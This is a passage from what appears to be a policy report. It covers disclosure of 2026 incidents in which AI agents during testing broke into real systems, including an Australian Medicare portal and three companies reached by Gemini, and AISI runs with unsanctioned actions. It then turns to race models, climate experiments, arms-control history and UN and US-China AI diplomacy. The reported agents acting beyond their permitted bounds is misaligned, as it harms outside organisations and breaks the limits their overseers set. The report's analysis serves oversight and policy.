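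The hearing also showed that the problem extended well beyond Medicare. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. In September, Australian ministers had spoken of Medicare and three other websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as calling the agents' activity there "entirely normal". By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites.

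Kwon said OpenAI now notifies those affected even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. As evidence, he cited a more recent breach that the company had reported to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI was also searching its records back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting.

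### Two weeks inside the Australian government

Documents the government tabled on 23 November show that the information also moved slowly after it reached Australia. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and began validating it after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The minister's advisers heard on 17 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute on 19 September, nine days after the email.

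Services Australia had classed the incident as low in impact. That was reasonable by the usual standards of computer security, because OpenAI had reported no access to patient records. A briefing for the minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. But the incident was important because an AI agent had broken into a government system without instructions to do so. A procedure that ranks incidents by the data lost would not take this into account.

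The government also had reasons to stay silent. On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Some caution made sense, because announcing a flaw before the portal was offline could have attracted other attackers. But the portal had been offline for nine days when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. He justifiably criticised OpenAI for taking too long, though his own government accounted for 14 of the 97 days.

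### Google's decision not to publish

Google is the clearest case of a company that knew and chose not to tell the public. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant companies in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed the Gemini incidents about seven weeks later, on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them.

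Reports differ on who found the incidents. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) says Irregular alerted Google, while The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports Google's claim that it detected them itself. Both accounts could be true if Irregular's warning led Google to search its records. Either way, nobody noticed the incidents for about two months or more.

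Google argued that the hacks didn't warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty programme, in which companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems for payment. The comparison is weak because Gemini hacked the companies after mistaking them for part of its test, not at their invitation. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that models were carrying out real cyberattacks outside their permitted bounds, whether or not any damage followed.

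Google did tell the three affected companies. It also believed the episode reflected well on Gemini, which stopped each time it identified a system as real, whereas one of Anthropic's models had carried on in the same situation. Even evidence that a developer considers favourable can therefore stay private, and an assessor comparing how models behaved in these tests would have had no data on Google's until September.

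In August, Meta disclosed a similar incident involving Irregular. Meta said the case involved no sophisticated attack, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Which duties to report applied

Companies made most of these disclosures voluntarily. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which is little use when that organisation doesn't know about it. In October, Australia was still considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and its government now has more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

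California and the European Union require frontier developers to report certain incidents, but whether an incident must be reported depends largely on how much harm it caused. California's law gives developers 15 days after discovery to report a "critical safety incident", which mostly means one involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. A developer could argue that most of the 2026 cases fell below these thresholds, and it is unclear whether the EU duty covers an internal research prototype. Companies may still have filed confidential reports.

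OpenAI introduced its own reporting framework on 16 September. According to an Australian official's email, which cites news coverage, the deadlines are six business days for incidents "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer deadline would have fallen on 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But if OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, it can also decide when the deadline period begins.

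If the law had required developers to notify victims within three days of discovering an incident, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Anthropic's notices would have gone out no earlier, because it took three days anyway. The deadline would not have helped either company discover its incident sooner.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could discourage developers from looking for incidents. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records, and each case it finds brings more criticism. A company that never searched would have less to report. The reporting duty would work better if it also required companies to monitor tests as they run and to keep and review the records.

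### How the news crossed borders

Australia got the news from an email that a private company sent to a public inbox. The published timeline shows no warning from the US government up to 19 September. The Australian Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI directly. In the Gemini case, a Google spokesperson said that the company had notified authorities, but Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* does not name them or give a date. AISI dealt directly with GitHub, the American platform that its agents had used. The United States and China announced an incident channel on 25 September, too late for any of these cases.

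The information spread more through publication than through any official channel. OpenAI's statement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its records, and by the end of the month Irregular had warned its other clients. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach during its wider review after the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own cases.

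Incident databases depend on such disclosures, so they can't replace them. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, is dated 1 September but covers incidents that began in April. Such a monitor couldn't have listed the Medicare breach before late September. Researchers who sort its entries by publication date may also see a surge in late summer, although part of the increase came from companies searching old records.

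### Why nobody can give a rate

Two of the reports give the number of test runs. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The second rate is about 1,900 times the first, but AISI's agents weren't necessarily that much more dangerous, because AISI deliberately gave them internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into a real organisation's systems.

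Comparisons between models have similar problems. In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The runs weren't independent, because some agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, so one run outside the limits could lead to several more.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard each company looks, so a developer with none may have safer models or may not have searched. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no case like OpenAI's in them. That is useful evidence, but Anthropic's first count of incidents elsewhere wasn't final. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions a fourth incident that Anthropic reported after its July disclosure.

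These cases can't show how common successful concealment is, because incidents that stayed hidden are not among them. Recent incidents are missing too. A breach on 1 October 2026 would not become public until 6 January 2027 if it took as long to come out as the one at Medicare.

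## Whether uncertainty weakens cooperation: models, laboratory games and earlier treaties

Governments have a poor shared picture of frontier AI, but this doesn't necessarily make them cooperate less. They may have other reasons to compete, and they sometimes sign agreements while scientists still disagree. In some models, rivals take fewer risks when they know less about each other. Better information helps most when states would hold back if they could trust their rivals to do the same. It can do harm when closely matched rivals learn from it how small the gap between them is.

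### A game of trust

In a simple model, two states can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back until they can make it safer. The table shows one state's payoffs, using invented numbers, and the rival's payoffs mirror them.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Both states like joint restraint best, but each fears being the only one to hold back. Joint restraint and joint racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Which one they end up in depends on trust. If a state puts the chance that its rival restrains at *p*, it expects 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. It restrains only if

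4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* > 2/3.

A state that puts the chance at 0.6 therefore races, even though it would prefer joint restraint. Now suppose an assessor who is right 90% of the time reports that the rival is restraining. By Bayes' rule, the state's estimate rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93,

and it restrains. The same report from an assessor who is right 55% of the time raises the estimate only to 0.65, so the state still races. In this example the assessor needs to be right just over 57% of the time. A more suspicious state that starts at 0.3 would need an assessor who is right more than 82% of the time.

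An accurate assessor can also end cooperation. A state that puts the probability of its rival's restraint at 0.8 would restrain without any report. If the 90% accurate assessor reports that the rival is racing, the estimate drops to 0.31 and the state races. About three in ten such reports are wrong, and in those cases the state races against a rival that was holding back. If only one state gets the reports and the rival's choice doesn't depend on them, the informed state gains on average, but the two states' combined payoff falls from 7.0 to about 6.8.

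Reports about a rival's intentions cannot bring about cooperation if racing is too attractive. If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival were 5 instead of 3, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to supporters of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and disputes it. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, makes the opponent more likely to race, and may bring smaller benefits than supporters think.

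Evidence about danger can change which game the states believe they are in. Suppose leaders who value winning alone at 5 learn that any race, by one state or both, has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Winning alone is then worth 3 and joint racing 1.2, and a state restrains if it puts *p* above about 0.55. But even an accurate finding may achieve nothing if only one government accepts it, because a government that still values winning at 5 will race, and the other has to expect that.

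The two international AI assessments mainly provide this kind of evidence and contain little about whether a particular government is showing restraint. They could make racing look less attractive, but a government that already wants joint restraint and doubts its rival would need a report on that rival's conduct.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

In one well-known model, information makes disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds,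 where *e* is the enmity between them.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is therefore worth almost *s* − *Δ* to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can prevent a challenge by keeping its safety low enough that

*s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

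At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A leader who is only 0.1 ahead has to cut safety to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
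|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When teams don't know their own capabilities, they can't tell whether cutting safety would win them the race, so they take fewer risks. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful and weak ones gamble, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams can be as reckless as two weak ones if they are close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, shown in the third row. Open information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skimping on safety greatly improves a team's chance of winning.

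The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a range of 2, the three chances of disaster are 60%, 67% and 67%. A government worried about this result should perhaps care more about the number of serious competitors than about how much they publish.

The model also leaves out much of what an international assessment is for. Its teams can't make agreements, and they already know exactly how much danger each cut in safety creates. The model therefore offers some evidence about the effects of publishing who is ahead, but none about the effects of publishing that a safeguard doesn't work. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach.

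Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and got a different answer. In the older model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the performances of two states, capability minus safety as before, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

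where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 60% of the time if *m* is 2, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20.

When luck matters, a close rival only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety, so it is less tempted to do so. Openness can then do more good than harm, because a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches about 6, and riskier above that. The case in which states know nothing remains at least as safe as private information, but Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it unrealistic, since states usually have some idea of their own abilities.

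Nobody has measured how decisive a race in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody is sure what will work, and more decisive near the end. Nuclear physicists, for example, published important results on fission around 1940 but kept later results secret once a bomb seemed achievable. Openness about AI capabilities might therefore be safer now than in a few years, though a government that thinks the race is nearly over would conclude the opposite.

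Real people may not behave as these models predict. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technologies, a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simulated AI race chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead. They also chose it more often after their opponent had done so. These findings come from exploratory analyses and need replication before anyone relies on them. If they hold, an assessment showing that a government is behind could make that government less careful.

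The causation can also run the other way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, rivalry may be why states both hide information and refuse to cooperate, and better assessments would address only the missing information.

### Why a state may refuse to be inspected

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states so often reject inspections that could deter secret cheating. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but monitoring also shows the inspecting side where the other side is weak. If monitoring reveals too much, the inspecting side may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

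Suppose inspectors must be able to catch cheating 70% of the time to deter it, but any scheme that catches more than 50% also exposes military secrets that are dangerous to reveal. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. If a new method reveals less and raises the upper limit to 80%, any level from 70% to 80% would be acceptable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing else of military value, no matter how tempting it is to cheat.

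They use this to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors before the 2003 war, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and question staff at the office that hid weapons programmes and also organised his bodyguards. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Outsiders couldn't tell whether he was hiding weapons or protecting himself, just as they can't tell what a company is protecting when it stays silent.

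Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could watch a battleship during the years it took to build, whereas a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Verifying limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, or what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

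The Cold War is the most useful comparison, because the same two states failed to agree on limits for a class of missiles and later succeeded. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American officials proposed inspections at any missile site at any time. They later realised they couldn't accept such inspections on their own territory. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, they proposed inspecting only one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated all of both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles.

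This supports Coe and Vaynman's argument but doesn't settle it, because Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader between the two rounds and might have wanted an agreement for other reasons. Coe and Vaynman reply that Soviet leaders had reassessed what inspections would expose and decided that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. Both explanations could be partly right. Coe and Vaynman also examined a few cases in detail, which makes it harder to know how often the trade-off prevents agreement in general.

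For AI, the trade-off is probably severe. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and the same data centre can run a chatbot and later train a military system. To check what it is doing, inspectors might have to look at code, training methods or weights, which a rival would most like to steal. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for similar reasons.

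A neutral monitor could help by telling each side only whether the other had complied. Both sides would need to trust that the monitor was competent, would report cheating, and had no spies on its staff. Brundage and colleagues intend the highest of their proposed levels of AI audit for this role, but it is still untried.

The trade-off is milder for an assessment than for a treaty. A government can learn that a model is good at hacking without seeing its weights, and may already be able to test the public version. But such a test wouldn't show that a rival had stopped training a more powerful model, which governments would have to verify under an agreement on restraint.

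### Laboratory games about a climate threshold

The best experimental evidence on shared uncertainty comes from climate research. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students in Germany played for real money in groups of ten. Each group had to buy enough poker chips, which represented emissions cuts, to avoid a catastrophe.

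Each player had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that they couldn't spend but could lose. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, no matter who had bought it. If the number of chips the group bought fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged how many chips they would buy, but the pledges weren't binding.

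Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The other forty knew only a range around 150, and a computerised wheel picked the exact number after they had bought their chips.

| Threshold | Players who kept their pledges | How the ten groups did |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98% | Eight avoided catastrophe |
| 145–155 | 80% | Four were certain to avoid it; the other six had at least a 30% chance |
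| 140–160 | 55% | None avoided it |
| 135–165 | 46% | None avoided it |
| 100–200 | 18% | None avoided it, though one lowered its risk by 7% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted. If the group is on course to buy exactly enough chips to be safe, a player who buys one expensive chip fewer saves €0.95, because the chip costs €1 and returns €0.05. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip adds a 10% chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player does better to buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the added risk is 5% and the expected loss €0.75, so the player does better to keep the money. The saving equals the expected loss when the range is about 15.8 chips wide.

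The players had a financial reason to cooperate. With a threshold between 140 and 160, a group could make itself completely safe if everyone bought 16 chips, and each player would go home with €32. If nobody bought any, each would have €16. None of the ten groups with this threshold range achieved the better result.

Contributions changed in the same way. They clustered near the amount the group needed when the threshold was certain or nearly so. As the range of possible thresholds widened, players increasingly bought either nothing or only the ten cheap chips. In the groups with the widest range, only two of the 100 players bought all 20 chips.

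This result suggests that slightly better assessments may not bring slightly more cooperation. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made pledges more reliable, but no group succeeded. Narrowing it further to 10 made a large difference, though with ten groups per treatment the exact success rates are uncertain. The difference between eight groups out of ten and four isn't statistically significant.

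What people are uncertain about also matters. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about where the threshold for catastrophe lay undermined cooperation, but uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do didn't. If this holds for AI, governments need to agree on which capability or action is too dangerous, but not on how bad a disaster would be. Companies' conflicting risk thresholds suggest that such agreement is a long way off.

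Better information may also arrive too late. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this in Australia with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

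Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these groups got an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $108 to $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably. A vaguer warning, with a range of $84 to $156, didn't have this effect. An AI assessment that arrives after the race has started might likewise have to be very precise to change anyone's mind.

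Players in these experiments knew the odds, but with AI, nobody can truthfully tell a government that every value in a given range is equally likely. In its review of this research, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments found that groups did worse when they didn't know the odds, while others found no significant effect.

There are good reasons not to generalize from these students to states. The students had equal wealth and one simple task, and they could neither sign a binding agreement nor punish anyone who broke a pledge. States face domestic critics, remember how others have behaved, and can withhold trade. They also employ scientists and negotiators, who may understand the incentives better than a student does after five practice rounds, but understanding the incentives is what leads a player to stop buying chips.

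The climate game also differs from AI in that one player's extra chips can make up for another's selfishness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the least cautious AI developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If so, nine careful states couldn't compensate for a reckless tenth, and each would have even less reason to make sacrifices alone. States could also find it harder to notice a defection, because governments can't see what a foreign laboratory is training, whereas the students in the game saw what everyone had bought.

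### Four earlier cases

The evidence from earlier agreements is more mixed than that from the experiments. In the table, "consensus" means broad agreement among scientists or officials on the facts that mattered most.

| Case | Who held the data | How fast the facts changed | Agreement or consensus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Public researchers; a few companies knew their own production | Over years, with one sudden discovery in 1985 | The 1987 treaty slightly preceded consensus on what caused the ozone hole |
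| Climate | Public researchers and governments | Over decades | A general treaty came early; cuts followed slowly as consensus grew |
| Nuclear tests | The testing states knew the details; foreign seismologists could detect large blasts | Methods improved over years | A partial ban preceded consensus on detecting underground tests; the full ban followed better detection |
| Missile gap | The Soviet government, until American satellites could check | Within a few years | Limits came about a decade after the United States learned the facts |

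The ozone treaty is the clearest evidence that states can act before the science is complete. In 1974 chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still making the research flights that linked the hole to chlorine from CFCs. Strong evidence of the cause followed within months, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs altogether.

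The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had an easier problem than AI negotiators do. Anyone with the right instruments could measure the gases in the air, whatever companies said about them. A small number of firms made most of the CFCs, and they expected to sell substitutes. Barrett and Dannenberg also credit the treaty's trade restrictions, which gave countries a reason to join even if they would rather have left the effort to others. The treaty required regular scientific reviews, and its members could tighten the cuts as evidence came in.

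Climate assessments show that a good shared understanding of a problem can achieve little by itself. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 and approve its summaries, so few scientific findings have more official support, yet greenhouse gas concentrations have kept rising. Governments agree on a target of keeping warming well below 2°C, but the target is more a political choice than a scientific finding. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord attributed the 2°C limit to "the scientific view", but Hurlstone and colleagues object that no such view exists. Scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are.

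The laboratory games suggest that the lack of a precise threshold weakened cooperation on climate change. Cutting emissions is also expensive, the benefits come late, and each country gains by leaving the work to others, so we can't tell from the climate case how much more states would have done with a precise threshold. But the case does show that a respected assessment and strong agreement on the main facts aren't enough on their own.

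Nuclear test monitoring is a closer parallel to AI, because rivals had to interpret contested measurements of each other's secret activities. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists agreed in Geneva on a plan for a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Within months, new American data suggested that the network would be worse at distinguishing small underground explosions from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The Soviet side rejected the data and suspected that the inspections the Americans wanted were a cover for spying. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

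The two sides never resolved this dispute, but together with Britain they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect violations from outside, and left underground testing legal. Limiting the agreement to what they could observe probably achieved more than another year of argument about seismology would have. States adopted a complete ban in 1996, after detection had improved a great deal. The treaty provides for an international monitoring network that shares its data with all members. But better measurement didn't guarantee agreement, and the treaty still hasn't entered into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

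The missile gap is the standard example of a race that grew out of bad information. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to discourage the Americans. Instead, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

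Emery-Xu and colleagues think the missile race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. Their own figures make this doubtful for the later part of the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. The Manhattan Project similarly continued after it became apparent that Germany would lose the Second World War. A false belief about a rival can start a race, but correcting that belief may not stop the race once governments have set up budgets and organisations to run it.

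Accurate information did help later negotiations. Coe and Vaynman compare an attempt to limit long-range missiles that failed in 1964 with SALT I, which produced an agreement in 1972. They argue that SALT I succeeded because satellites could by then count missile silos, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

### Which of these features frontier AI shares

Frontier AI most resembles the missile gap in that the developers hold the data, and outsiders have to guess what unreleased systems can do. But once a company publishes a model's weights, rivals can test the model within days, which they couldn't do with a missile, so each side can correct some of its mistakes about the other's systems without spies.

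Frontier AI development resembles nuclear testing in what outsiders can see. Satellites can find a large data centre, much as seismometers could detect a large explosion, but they can't show what the computers are doing. A training run needn't send out any signal comparable to the seismic waves from an underground test, which other countries can record, so outside observers may have less to work with than seismologists did in 1958.

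Testers can show that one AI model hacks better than another, but no one knows what level of skill would make a catastrophe likely, just as the threshold for catastrophe in climate change is uncertain. A visible shock could focus attention, as the ozone hole did, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may have begun to do so. But the ozone hole reappeared every spring and any country could measure it, whereas outsiders investigating an AI incident usually need the developer's records.

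None of the four cases changed as fast as AI does. The general ozone treaty of March 1985 contained no cuts. The Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later, which is quick for diplomacy. If the time horizon of AI systems keeps doubling every four months, it will double seven or eight times during a negotiation of that length. An agreement that named a particular test or score could be useless before anyone signed it. The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews and adjustable limits would suit AI better, but the four years it allows between reviews would be far too long.

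Frontier AI shares one advantage with the ozone case, in that a few companies build the leading systems. But CFC makers could replace a harmful product with one that did much the same job. An AI developer that gives up a more capable model may have nothing equally valuable to sell, and its government may think it is also giving up military power. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact that would compensate a state for this. The laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether such a pact can work depends on how far the laggard is behind. The two states would therefore need some agreement on the size of the gap, but estimates of China's lag behind the United States range from two months to eight.

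The 1963 test ban and the naval treaties suggest starting with what rivals can already check for themselves. For AI, this might include the behaviour of released models and the existence of very large data centres. An agreement limited to these would not cover secret models, just as the test ban did not cover underground explosions. But governments would have less reason to refuse it, because they would not have to reveal their most valuable secrets.

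## AI diplomacy since 2023 and the dispute over the assessors

Governments have held summits, votes and talks on frontier AI since 2023, but none of the resulting agreements limits how powerful a system a company may build. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Yoshua Bengio think that governments have lacked the understanding they need. Guterres expects the UN Panel to enable all countries, "regardless of their technological capacity, to engage on an equal footing" (Euronews, 2026). Bengio said in a statement published by the United Nations, "To act effectively, global policymakers must understand these systems."

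The competing explanation is that governments already understand enough, and that rivalry, commercial interests and sovereignty determine what they do. One way to test the two explanations is to look at whether governments disagreed about the facts of AI, who gains and loses from it, or who has the authority to assess it and set rules.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union declared at Bletchley in November 2023 that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed the declaration before either international assessment existed. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made safety promises and several governments agreed to link their AI institutes.

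The consensus broke down in Paris in February 2025, about two weeks after the first full *International AI Safety Report* came out. Some 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. US Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on governance and neglected national security. Neither country gave the Safety Report's findings as a reason.

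The second edition of the report appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The evidence of danger had grown, but the summits' official titles had moved from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Guterres told reporters before the New Delhi summit that he would use it to explain the new scientific panel's role to heads of state, according to the United Nations. The panel did not yet have any findings for him to present.

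### The vote on the UN Panel

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

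The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN shouldn't try to regulate technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition this century. Her objection was mainly about the UN's authority and, almost as much, about national interest. It can't have been about the Panel's findings, because the members hadn't met yet.

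Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions and helped to run a state-owned bank. The British representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

Countries without frontier developers mostly wanted a bigger say in AI governance. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, asked for a fair part in shaping it. Iran said that developing countries must be heard. China itself wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". These requests concern the distribution of AI's benefits more than the dangers of the newest models.

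Despite the large majority, governments had also disagreed earlier about control of the Panel. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before joining an American think tank, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more influence over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed on protecting the Panel from big technology companies. Governments could not settle the details, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the Panel to work out its own rules.

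### The Geneva Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the Panel published its *Preliminary Report*. UN News (2026) described the dialogue as two days of discussion among governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. Foreign ministries had very little time, which included a weekend, to read the report and change their positions, so the meeting is weak evidence about whether assessments influence governments.

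Technology executives also had their own UN-backed forum that week. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* describes plans for a commission to meet in Geneva on 8 July, with the chief executive of Salesforce and the president of Rwanda as co-chairs. Its members included the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission is separate from the Panel, but a delegate could easily have been unsure which of the two was supposed to be independent of the industry.

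### Did the United States and China hold their exchange?

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and China described them as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

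The White House said the US-China dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

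Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. By late November, neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The exchange took place on time if a conversation between the presidents counts. If it was meant to bring together officials who could compare testing methods, there is no clear public sign that it happened.

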